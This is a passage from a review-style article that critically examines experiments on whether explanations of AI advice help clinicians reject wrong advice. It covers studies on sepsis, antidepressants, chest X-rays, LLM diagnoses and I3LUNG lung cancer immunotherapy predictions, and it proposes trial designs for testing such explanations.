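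As in the earlier experiment, the doctors' ratings were a poor guide to their behaviour. They gave the explanations an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of the four types did not correlate with how often they looked at each one. Past cases received the lowest rating, 1.4. However, text takes more eye movements to read than a small chart, so a doctor could look at an explanation often because it was hard to follow.

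### 228 doctors and three formats of advice

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues used expert ratings to judge decisions. For each patient, their AI system finds the 100 most similar cases in a large American database and groups them by the treatment they received over the next four hours. It recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate.

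This method is open to confounding by indication. The example screen in the paper recommends stopping fluids and gradually withdrawing all vasopressors. Doctors usually do this when a patient is recovering, so a low death rate among such patients is unsurprising. The system compares patients with similar severity scores, but a score may not show whether they are getting better or worse.

On the records of 6,928 patients, the system's recommendations scored better overall than the treatment doctors had given. They scored no better in complex cases, such as those of patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. The researchers chose six complex cases for their experiment because doctors are most likely to want help with these.

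They recruited 228 American critical care physicians, who each treated four to six of these patients on paper. One randomly chosen case came without advice. For the rest, each doctor saw one of three formats:

- "Recommended Treatment" named the single treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death.
- "Options to Consider" named two or three treatments with low estimated risks.
- "Options to Avoid" named one to three treatments with the highest estimated risks.

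The researchers expected the last two formats to protect doctors from bad advice, because they leave more of the decision to the doctor.

Five experienced specialists had rated every possible treatment for each patient from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the AI's advice. A decision was "optimal" if it had the highest rating for that patient. One to four of the 14 to 16 possible treatments met this standard. The top rating was only 5 for some patients, so an "optimal" decision was the best option in the panel's judgement but would not necessarily have saved the patient.

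| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. They also did significantly better than doctors who saw options to avoid, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

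The difference between 56.3% and 31.8% shows that doctors didn't follow the advice blindly, but not that the advice helped them. Doctors without advice already chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and the increase to 56.3% was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). The preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings, also found a difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid, but it was barely significant (p = 0.049).

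Each recommendation is either optimal for the patient or not, so a rate of 31.8% suggests that the system was right about two of the six cases. The results could be quite different with six other patients.

### How doctors improved weak recommendations

To measure how closely doctors followed the advice, Sivaraman and colleagues placed the treatments on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other. They counted how often doctors chose the recommended treatment or one that was a single step away in either fluids or vasopressors.

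Doctors who saw a single recommendation chose that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for doctors without advice. The increase was about the same for good and poor recommendations, so doctors did adopt some bad advice. But they also adjusted it, and the share who chose a treatment adjacent to a poor recommendation rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, though this increase was not significant on its own. For good recommendations, that share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%.

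One of the patients was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53, who had already received a litre of fluid and was slightly breathless. Doctors could choose a conditional plan, such as giving some fluid and starting a vasopressor only if her blood pressure did not respond. The system could not recommend such a plan, because its calculations covered only fixed treatments. Yet doctors who saw its recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a conditional vasopressor plan than doctors without advice.

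In an earlier study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), members of the same group built a clinical tool based on the AI Clinician. They saw a similar pattern, with clinicians accepting part of a recommendation and changing the rest. An experiment that records only whether a doctor followed the advice would miss this partial acceptance.

The researchers think that an unexpected recommendation made doctors reconsider the patient, but only seven of the 158 participants who left comments said so. The researchers also added the grid analysis after collecting the data. Adjusting the advice worked well partly because the poor recommendations were often close to a good treatment. If a system's advice is wrong by several steps, a doctor who adjusts it by one step will still give the wrong treatment.

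The other formats worked less well. Doctors who saw several options to consider moved towards them whether the options were good or poor, and one complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". When the system warned against a treatment that the experts had rated highly, the share of doctors who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

### What the explanations added

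The three formats differed in which treatments they named, but not in how the system explained them. The single recommendation came with a note that it was based on the outcomes of 100 similar patients, but without a list of influential features or a medical reason for the treatment. Doctors still improved on weak recommendations. They had the patient's history, examination and test results, and could judge the advice against these.

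In their comments, 23 participants asked for a causal explanation, one of the two most common themes, and 13 wanted references to the medical literature. The system had no basis for a causal explanation, because its advice rested only on which treatments were associated with fewer deaths among similar patients.

In both the simulation and the American experiment, doctors corrected much of the bad advice, but some of it still influenced their decisions. Neither study shows that explanations helped doctors correct it. The 2023 experiment is the only one of the three that compared advice with and without an explanation, and it measured doses but not whether they were right. The benefit of explanations for sepsis decisions is therefore unproven, but the evidence is too limited to rule it out.

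A better experiment would randomly show or hide the explanation, use both good and bad advice, and judge every decision by a standard set in advance. The explanations would have to come from the model that produced the advice, so that they could change when the advice changed. In the simulation, doctors failed to stop 17% of unsafe recommendations. If explanations halved that rate, researchers would need about 240 decisions on unsafe advice with explanations and 240 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard power calculation. They would need more if each doctor made several decisions, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike.

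Such an experiment should also count how often doctors reject good advice. An explanation that made them suspicious of all advice would lead them to accept fewer dangerous doses, but patients would then get no benefit from the system. The opposite danger is automation bias, or trusting the system too much. An experiment on antidepressants tested for this by attaching explanations to deliberately wrong advice.

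## Antidepressants and respiratory failure: explanations attached to wrong advice

Two large experiments gave clinicians deliberately wrong advice and attached an explanation to only some of it. One was about choosing antidepressants and the other about diagnosing respiratory failure.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, but it can also be very strong in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

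Doctors should aim for appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether an explanation helps doctors reject wrong advice. Suppose a model gives correct advice for 80 of 100 patients. For simplicity, assume that doctors always choose correctly when they reject wrong advice and always choose incorrectly when they reject correct advice.

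| Explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 62 |
| Makes all advice more convincing | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 74 |
| Helps doctors tell right from wrong | 60 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 74 |

Both explanations raise accuracy by 12 points, but doctors shown the first one follow 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations. Experiments therefore need to report doctors' decisions separately for right and wrong advice.

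### Choosing an antidepressant

About a third of patients with depression are still not in remission after trying up to four antidepressants, so doctors have good reason to want help choosing one. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested such recommendations on 220 American clinicians, 195 of them in psychiatry.

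Each clinician chose a drug in 17 invented patient cases. Five cases came without advice, eight with correct advice and four with wrong advice. The researchers made up the advice but told clinicians that each recommendation came from a different machine-learning model, to keep them from forming a general view of how accurate the advice was.

Five specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as best (1 point), fair (0.5) or worst (0). Correct advice was a top-rated drug, and wrong advice was a bottom-rated one. For example, the wrong advice for a patient with heart disease from high blood pressure was venlafaxine, which can raise blood pressure. The screen also listed four reasonable alternatives.

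Some recommendations had no explanation, and others had a placebo explanation stating that the advice used the patient's diagnosis codes. The third version, a feature explanation, listed four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction. The fourth gave prescribing rules from two specialists, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

Without advice, clinicians scored 0.357 on average (95% confidence interval 0.333 to 0.381). With advice, they scored:

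| Explanation | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 (0.355–0.433) | 0.298 (0.250–0.345) |
| Placebo | 0.357 (0.318–0.397) | 0.311 (0.262–0.359) |
| Features | 0.397 (0.356–0.437) | 0.262 (0.214–0.310) |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 (0.352–0.428) | 0.327 (0.277–0.376) |
| *All versions* | *0.384 (0.365–0.403)* | *0.299 (0.275–0.322)* |

Wrong advice significantly lowered the score, while correct advice did not significantly raise it. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations are not enough to prevent over-reliance. They also suggest that simple explanations can increase it, because clinicians did worst when wrong advice came with a list of features.

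The evidence for this last point is weak. The score of 0.262 is significantly lower than the score without any advice, but that difference combines the effect of the wrong advice with the effect of the explanation. The effect of the explanation alone is the difference between 0.262 and 0.298, the score for wrong advice without an explanation. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the effect of adding the features could be anywhere from a drop of 0.10 to a rise of 0.03. The prescribing rules may have helped a little, but their effect is just as uncertain.

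Under-reliance on the advice lowered these clinicians' scores more than over-reliance did. Someone who followed every recommendation, including the wrong ones, would have scored 0.667 on the cases with advice. The clinicians scored 0.356 on those cases, almost exactly their score without advice. They made little use of the correct recommendations, whichever explanation they saw.

The scores are also surprisingly low, since a clinician who always chose a fair drug would have scored 0.5. Practising psychiatrists may disagree with the five specialists, all of whom came from the north-eastern United States. Some participants may also have answered carelessly. The researchers recruited them online over two days and gave each a $20 gift card. Participants who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, about as often as someone picking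 one of the 24 drugs at random. Careless answers would make the effects of both advice and explanations look smaller than they are.

### Diagnosing respiratory failure

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

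Each participant saw two patients without AI predictions, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. The study randomly assigned participants to see the predictions with explanations (226 people) or without them (231). The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

The biased models used irrelevant information. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained this model to recognise age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, so a clinician could in principle have seen that the prediction was based on bones instead of lungs.

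Accuracy without a model was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table gives the change from this figure in percentage points:

| Model | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Accuracy was therefore about 62% with the biased models alone and 64% when clinicians also saw the heatmaps. The difference was 2.3 points before rounding, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not reduce the harm. However, the interval includes a useful benefit, since a gain of 7.2 points would recover well over half of the accuracy lost to the biased models. Even then, clinicians with heatmaps would have been less accurate than clinicians without any model.

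To detect the error, a clinician had to know that the coloured areas had most influenced the prediction and realise that bones provide little information about pneumonia. Many hospital doctors have probably never used a heatmap. Training might improve the result, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Why a treatment error may be harder to spot

A later laboratory test can often confirm or refute a diagnosis, but no test can show that a patient would have done better on another treatment.

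The biased X-ray model also had an obviously irrelevant reason for its prediction, whereas the reasons behind bad treatment advice can be accurate and medically sensible. In the radiotherapy example, fast tumour growth did shorten survival, so the attribution was correct, but it supported withholding a treatment that worked. Clinicians who overlook a heatmap of the wrong organ will probably also overlook this kind of error. The X-ray result may not apply directly to lists of features, though, which are easier to read than heatmaps.

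*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) studies a task closer to treatment choice. In two experiments, a faulty AI system labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment, although all patients recovered at the same rate. Physicians gave the treatment more often to the labelled patients and judged it more effective for them. Most kept this belief after seeing the patients' outcomes, even in the second experiment, where the treatment had no effect.

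The label in these experiments is a claim about the treatment effect, like the output of a treatment model. The results suggest that hospitals can't count on doctors to discover from experience that such a claim is false.

### Explanations from language models

Large language models can explain their advice in sentences, which doctors may find easier to check than a heatmap. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases with scans. One group worked without AI advice. The others saw advice from GPT-4, a model now several generations old, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

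| Format | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone (points) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.

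Step-by-step reasoning led to the largest gain, 7.2 points more than the single diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Radiologists followed the model's wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the single diagnosis, so the extra gain probably came mostly from cases in which the model was right. Spitzer and colleagues instead believe the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

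Part of the gain could also reflect better advice, because the model was right in 16 cases when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. The step-by-step format still had a significant advantage after statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. In the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 94% with the reasoning and 90% with the single diagnosis, which was not a significant difference. The researchers point out that this restriction removes the cases in which the advice mattered most.

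In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 physicians in Chengdu to diagnose five patients each. The physicians gave a diagnosis on their own, revised it after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and revised it again after reading the model's reasoning. Less experienced physicians improved, but specialists did not benefit significantly. When the model's list lacked the correct diagnosis, physicians often failed to improve or did worse, even though they could read its reasoning. Every physician saw the reasoning after the list, so we can't tell from this study how a group without the reasoning would have done.

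A language model can also turn a SHAP plot into a written clinical report. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 12 cardiologists rated such reports on heartbeat recordings. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. These ratings are opinions, and greater trust would be harmful when the prediction was wrong.

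### Liking, understanding and following are different things

Clinicians often like explanations. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. They compared three types of explanation: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals, and a short rule with two thresholds. Twelve of the 15 clinicians ranked the SHAP chart first, mainly because they could read it quickly.

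People can like an explanation without understanding it. Seven of the 15 were unsure at some point what the SHAP values or their units meant, although a brief explanation usually resolved this. Six at first misread the three counterfactual scenarios as measurements of one patient over time. In an earlier survey, reported in *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* (Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues, 2022), all eight responding staff at a Dublin clinic for motor neurone disease preferred predictions with explanations, but some were uncertain how to interpret the SHAP output. The researchers then replaced the plot with a simpler one and added a written description.

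Someone who understands the chart can still draw the wrong conclusion about treatment. One of the German cardiologists said they would use the SHAP chart when deciding on medication doses, although the model predicted only the risk of worsening. Another thought the counterfactuals showed which therapies to pursue. A third warned that a counterfactual with higher haemoglobin and lower risk might lead someone to give an inappropriate blood transfusion. This warning is right, because the counterfactuals are not causal claims.

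The interviews covered a single prediction and didn't test whether participants could recognise a wrong one. Nine participants thought the SHAP chart gave them some information about the model's accuracy, which it can't do.

Whether doctors follow advice is another separate question. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians in Pavia to look at predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital. Each clinician saw ten cases, each with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree, and a Bayesian network (a diagram of how the inputs and the outcome depend on each other). The clinicians again liked SHAP best.

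The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, although half of the predictions were wrong. Even if they agreed with every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. Bergomi and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias.

Two features of the study weaken that reading. It had no group without explanations, so the explanations may not have caused the high agreement. The researchers also counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what doctors had done during the pandemic. Some of those patients may have gone home because the hospital was full, or stayed because a doctor was being cautious, so a clinician who agreed with a "wrong" prediction might have made the better decision.

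The order of the cases could also have raised agreement. Each clinician saw the five correct predictions before the five wrong ones, which gave them time to build trust, as in the mammogram study. In a hospital, a model that has been right for months may likewise get less scrutiny when it makes a mistake.

None of these measures shows whether clinicians choose correctly, and clinicians' own ratings are a poor guide to that, as in the sepsis experiments. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians were about as confident with wrong advice (3.62 out of 5) as without advice (3.67). Among the explanations attached to wrong advice, clinicians were least accurate with the list of features but rated it most useful, although the differences in usefulness ratings were not significant.

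### What could help clinicians reject errors

None of these experiments clearly showed that explanations help people reject wrong advice. The most favourable results, the 2.3-point difference with heatmaps and the slightly higher score with prescribing rules, could both be due to chance. Haas and colleagues cite another study in which radiologists who saw heatmaps were more accurate overall than those who saw only predictions, but overruled wrong predictions less often. The invented example showed the same pattern, with an explanation that made all advice more convincing.

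Explanations have worked better when experts used them to examine a model before anyone relied on it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and used a priest's visit as a strong predictor. Clinicians can see at once that such a model could fail in a hospital where priests visit more or less often. A reviewer with time to study the model can find this kind of flaw more easily than a doctor who has only a few minutes to consider one patient.

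The content of an explanation probably matters when doctors choose a treatment. A prescribing rule connects a fact about the patient to a drug, so the doctor can check whether the recommended drug fits the rule. With a list of influential features, the doctor must work out that connection. The antidepressant results are consistent with an advantage for rules but too imprecise to confirm one.

The format of the advice may matter too. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses accepted it far more often than those who saw only one. Doctors treating sepsis did no better with several options than with a single recommendation. Neither result supports offering alternatives as a way to encourage independent thought.

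Another approach is to withhold some recommendations, which *From model failure to system harm* (2026) describes as a way to reduce automation bias. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023), a model checked chest X-rays for severe lung injury, and physicians read the ones it was uncertain about. This combination was more accurate than either alone, because the physicians did better than the model on the X-rays that were difficult for it.

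A treatment model could do the same if its developers measured how reliable each comparison of treatments was. For example, it could give no recommendation when too few similar patients had received one of the treatments. Under that rule, the head and neck cancer model would have made no recommendation for patients with tonsil cancer, because so few of them had surgery. Their doctors would not have needed an explanation to detect a poorly supported recommendation.

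## Lung cancer immunotherapy: explained predictions shown to oncologists

In the I3LUNG project, doctors saw a lung cancer model's real predictions for real patients, along with explanations, whereas the experiments with antidepressants and chest X-rays used deliberately wrong advice. The project's results appeared in *I3LUNG* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026), published as a preprint in January and in *Nature Medicine* in September.

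The patients had advanced non-small cell lung cancer, the most common form of the disease. Many of these tumours carry a protein called PD-L1, which switches off immune cells that would attack them. Immunotherapy blocks this signal. According to UChicago Medicine's *AI tool successfully predicts outcomes of immunotherapy in lung cancer* (2026), 20% to 30% of patients benefit in the long term, but most become resistant. The treatment can also inflame healthy organs, so doctors want to know in advance whom it will help. They rely heavily on the share of tumour cells that carry PD-L1, often giving immunotherapy alone when it is high and usually adding chemotherapy when it is low.

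### The models and the PD-L1 test

The researchers collected data on 2,396 patients from six centres in Italy, Germany, Greece, Israel, Spain and the United States. All patients had received immunotherapy, alone or with chemotherapy. The models predict survival and whether the tumour shrinks or stops growing (disease control).

UChicago Medicine reports an AUC of 0.77 for a model that uses clinical information and blood tests, and 0.88 for one that also uses scans and images of tumour tissue. A hospital deciding whether the larger model is worth the extra work should check that both figures come from the same patients. Those with complete scans and tissue samples may differ from other patients, for example because very ill patients sometimes have to start treatment before doctors can take a large sample.

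UChicago Medicine also reports that the models consistently outperformed the standard biomarkers. Other models have had mixed results against PD-L1. Deep-IO, which uses images of tumour tissue, had an AUC of 0.66 in validation, compared with 0.67 for PD-L1 (CancerNetwork, 2025). In *Integrating radiomics and real-world data*, a model that combined scans with clinical data predicted most outcomes better than PD-L1 did.

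But a model can predict outcomes better than PD-L1 and still be worse for choosing a treatment. Suppose the hospital in the first section's invented example had given everyone treatment A. Liver spread alone would then have had an AUC of 0.85, compared with only 0.55 for the gene variant that determined which treatment was better. A developer could truthfully report that liver spread predicted outcomes better than the variant did.

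Like the variant, PD-L1 may help predict which treatment will work better for a patient. In randomised trials, immunotherapy's advantage over chemotherapy has generally been larger for patients with high PD-L1. Many clinical and blood measurements, such as weight loss or signs of inflammation, are linked to shorter survival on either treatment. To show that a model can replace PD-L1 in treatment decisions, its developers would have to compare how well the model and PD-L1 identify patients who do better on one treatment than on the other.

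### What 20 physicians gained

Ten lung cancer specialists and ten other physicians reviewed 100 past cases. According to Qazinform's *AI helps doctors better predict cancer treatment outcomes*, the other ten were oncologists with other specialties and doctors in training. The physicians first judged each case alone, then received the model's prediction with an explanation of which data had influenced it.

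Physicians' accuracy in predicting disease control rose from 57% to 65% with the model. Without the model, they recognised 72% of the patients who achieved disease control, and with it they recognised 87%. They also became slightly more likely to predict control for patients who did not achieve it. UChicago Medicine describes 0.72 and 0.87 both as sensitivity (the share of patients with disease control whom physicians recognise) and as AUCs, but sensitivity fits better with an accuracy of only 65%.

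These percentages can be turned into numbers of patients. Let p be the share of patients who achieved disease control, and let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of the other patients whom physicians judged correctly without and with the model. Then

0.57 = 0.72p + q₁(1 − p)

0.65 = 0.87p + q₂(1 − p)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

0.08 = 0.15p − (q₁ − q₂)(1 − p)

Since q₂ was slightly lower than q₁, p must be more than 0.08/0.15, or about 53%, apart from rounding. If 60 of 100 patients achieved disease control, the results were roughly:

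| Prediction and outcome | Physicians alone | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Control predicted and achieved | 43 | 52 |
| Control predicted but not achieved | 26 | 27 |
| No control predicted, but achieved | 17 | 8 |
| No control predicted and none achieved | 14 | 13 |
| *Correct predictions* | *57* | *65* |

For every 100 patients, of whom 60 would achieve disease control, physicians recognised nine more of the 60 and gave false hope to one more of the other 40. If 55 or 65 would achieve disease control, physicians would have recognised eight to ten more of them and given false hope to at most two more of the others.

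In the example where 60 patients had disease control, predicting control for everyone would have been right 60 times, more often than the physicians were on their own. Part of their gain of eight correct predictions came from predicting control more often, for 79 patients instead of 69. Making ten more predictions of control at random would have added about two correct answers, so the other six probably reflect better judgement.

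UChicago Medicine hopes that better predictions will spare patients unnecessary side effects. This depends on the pessimistic predictions, because an optimistic one won't change the plan of an oncologist who already intends to give immunotherapy. If doctors had withheld immunotherapy whenever they predicted no disease control, they would have spared 14 patients an ineffective treatment without the model and 13 with it. The model would have reduced the number of patients wrongly denied immunotherapy from 17 to 8. Even so, more than a third of the patients denied it would have achieved disease control on it.

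### What the explanations contributed

The physicians saw the predictions and explanations together, so the study can't separate their effects. The gain of eight percentage points also includes the effect of reviewing each case a second time. The explanations might have added nothing to the gain, or even reduced it. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed one group that reviewed the cases twice without the model and another that saw predictions without explanations.

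The overall gain doesn't show how physicians handled the model's errors either. The slight increase in false hope could reflect automation bias, if physicians accepted some overly optimistic predictions.

UChicago Medicine reports that agreement between physicians rose from slight to moderate, which it interprets as a sign of more consistent reasoning. But 20 people who see the same prediction will tend to agree more, even if the prediction is wrong. If they all copied the model every time, they would agree perfectly and be exactly as accurate as the model.

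Physicians who were not lung cancer specialists improved the most. This could help hospitals without such specialists, but these physicians may also find it hardest to recognise a bad prediction. In the mammogram study, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most among the least experienced radiologists.

All the results also depend on the same 100 cases, and more readers would not solve this. If about 60 of these patients achieved disease control, the rise in recognition from 72% to 87% corresponds to only nine patients. A different set of cases could give a noticeably different result, even with the same physicians.

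### Predictions for a single treatment

Suppose the model predicts that a woman has a 40% chance of disease control with immunotherapy. If her chance on chemotherapy alone is 20%, she should probably have immunotherapy, but if it is 55%, chemotherapy may be better. Every patient in the data had immunotherapy, so the records can't be used to predict her outcome on chemotherapy alone.

Disease control also does not necessarily mean that immunotherapy worked. A tumour can remain stable because it was growing slowly, and in patients who also had chemotherapy, the chemotherapy may have shrunk it. An explanation could correctly list a patient's good general health as the main reason for an optimistic prediction and still give no reason to prefer immunotherapy.

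The data could in principle help doctors choose between immunotherapy alone and immunotherapy with chemotherapy, because some patients received each. But doctors use the combination more often when PD-L1 is low or the tumour is causing severe symptoms, so confounding by indication could distort the comparison.

The same gap occurs in other specialties. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* covers people taking GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and weight loss. It warns that inputs with large SHAP values may only be markers of severe disease or complex treatment. It also suggests the models may help plan individual treatment, although everyone in the data took the same type of drug.

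JNCCN 360's *Multicenter RNA and Pathology Analysis Predicts Immunotherapy Outcomes in NSCLC* (2025) describes a more useful comparison. Patients with low scores on another lung cancer model progressed early more often on immunotherapy alone than on chemotherapy. Such a result could justify choosing chemotherapy for them, provided the patients on the two treatments were otherwise similar.

In *CODE*, Lu, Covert and colleagues present methods for explaining such differences between treatments by finding the features that drive the effect in an individual patient. They still regard randomised trials as the gold standard for guiding treatment.

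I3LUNG also plans a decision aid for patients. According to the National Cancer Institute's *The I3LUNG project aims to achieve the highest performance in personalized medicine*, such aids set out the harms and benefits of each treatment option. The current models could provide a patient's prognosis on immunotherapy, but the figures for the alternatives would have to come from other sources, preferably randomised trials.

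### From better predictions to better outcomes

The European Union funds I3LUNG to develop tools that improve patients' survival and quality of life, according to its research database CORDIS. The reader study measured neither, since its 100 patients had already received their treatment. ICT&health's *AI voorspelt effect immunotherapie bij longkanker* notes that the results do not yet show better treatment outcomes in practice. The project is now enrolling more than 2,000 new patients at the same six centres. Data from these patients can show whether the predictions remain accurate, but the researchers also need a comparison group to learn whether patients live longer because doctors use the model.

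Many models that come with explanations have had even less testing with doctors. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* presents models for intensive care patients with an irregular heartbeat and uses SHAP to explain their predictions. The paper says the study did not test how clinicians understand the explanations or how the models affect decisions or patients, so it advises against using its web application to guide individual treatment.

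The MARS-ED trial in Maastricht tested a prognostic model in routine care by randomly assigning adults in the emergency department to standard care with or without a machine-learning score for the risk of death. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that the score had an AUC of 0.84, higher than that of the standard scores and at least as high as that of the doctors' intuition. But the score changed the treatment plan of only 1 in 644 patients. Hospital admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in both groups.

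The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the share of changed plans is only about 0.9%, so the score had little chance to help or harm anyone. In a subgroup, doctors rated its added value as low, which makes sense if they already knew who was seriously ill. The trial shows that an accurate prognosis can leave treatment almost unchanged, but it does not show what an explanation would have added, because it only compared having the score with not having it.

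Researchers can come closer to guiding treatment choice by building models from randomised trials. *Personalized evidence based medicine* cites the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who observed in the 1960s that trials show which treatment is better on average, but not what will happen to a particular patient. The paper distinguishes models that predict a patient's risk from models that also include features that change a treatment's relative effect. The lung cancer decision probably needs the second kind, because PD-L1 seems to be such a feature.

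NZ Doctor's *Machine learning poised to revolutionise clinical trials and improve patient outcomes* describes an example from intensive care. Researchers used one randomised trial to predict how higher or lower oxygen levels would affect each patient's risk of death, then tested the predictions in a second trial. In such a test, they can look at patients who the model predicts would do better with less oxygen, and compare those randomly assigned to less with those randomly assigned to more. Because assignment was random, doctors' judgement about the patients did not influence who received which level.

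### A trial that would answer the question

The obvious design is a cluster trial with three groups of oncologists. The first works as usual, the second sees a model's survival predictions under each treatment, and the third sees the same predictions with explanations. The difficulty is that the trial would need to be large, because the effect on survival equals the share of patients whose treatment changes multiplied by the average gain for those patients.

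Suppose the predictions change treatment for 20% of patients and raise their two-year survival by 10 percentage points. Survival in the whole group then rises by 2 points, say from 50% to 52%. By a standard power calculation, a trial would need about 9,800 patients per group to detect this, before adjusting for similar outcomes among patients of the same oncologist. If explanations changed treatment for another 5% of patients and helped them just as much, survival in the whole group would rise by a further 0.5 points, and detecting that would take about 157,000 patients per group.

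A smaller trial could concentrate on disagreements between the doctor and the model. It could compare immunotherapy alone with immunotherapy plus chemotherapy, in patients for whom guidelines allow both:

1. The oncologist records a treatment plan.
2. The model recommends a treatment, and chance decides whether the oncologist also sees an explanation.
3. The oncologist records whether they accept the recommendation.
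4. If the recommendation differs from the original plan, and the oncologist and the patient consider both treatments acceptable, chance decides which one the patient receives.

The trial has four groups, because patients receive either the treatment their oncologist planned or the one the model recommended, and the oncologist either saw an explanation or did not. If following the model raised two-year survival from 50% to 60% among patients for whom the two treatments differ, the trial would need about 385 patients on each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the model and the oncologist disagreed about one patient in five, the researchers would have to screen about 3,850 people to find those 770.

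The trial could also show whether explanations help oncologists decide when to follow the model. These invented results give the gain in two-year survival from following the recommendation instead of the original plan:

| | Oncologist accepted the advice | Oncologist rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | +10 points | +10 points |
| With explanation | +20 points | 0 points |

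The oncologists' acceptance was unrelated to whether the advice helped when they saw no explanation, but when they saw one, they accepted the advice that helped and rejected the advice that made no difference. If the oncologists accepted half of the recommendations, a trial would need about 3,100 patients with disagreements to detect a contrast this large. That is a big trial, but far smaller than one measuring the effect of explanations on all patients' survival.

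The main endpoint should be overall survival, because a stable tumour on a scan doesn't guarantee a longer life. The researchers should also measure severe side effects and quality of life. Adding chemotherapy could lengthen life by a few weeks but make most of that time worse, and patients may reasonably differ on whether this is worth it.

An independent committee should regularly compare deaths and severe side effects between the groups, both overall and separately for older patients and those with low PD-L1. The committee needs stopping rules set in advance. If it tested the data five times at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 14%. It shouldn't rely on the model's AUC to detect harm, since van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that AUC can rise while patients are being harmed.

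The committee should also review every recommendation that an oncologist considered too dangerous to test. Those patients would not enter the randomized comparison, so a model that often gave dangerous advice could otherwise look safe. The developers should keep the model unchanged during the trial, or record each new version, so that doctors know which version the results apply to.

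## Rules in the United States and the European Union that rely on explanations

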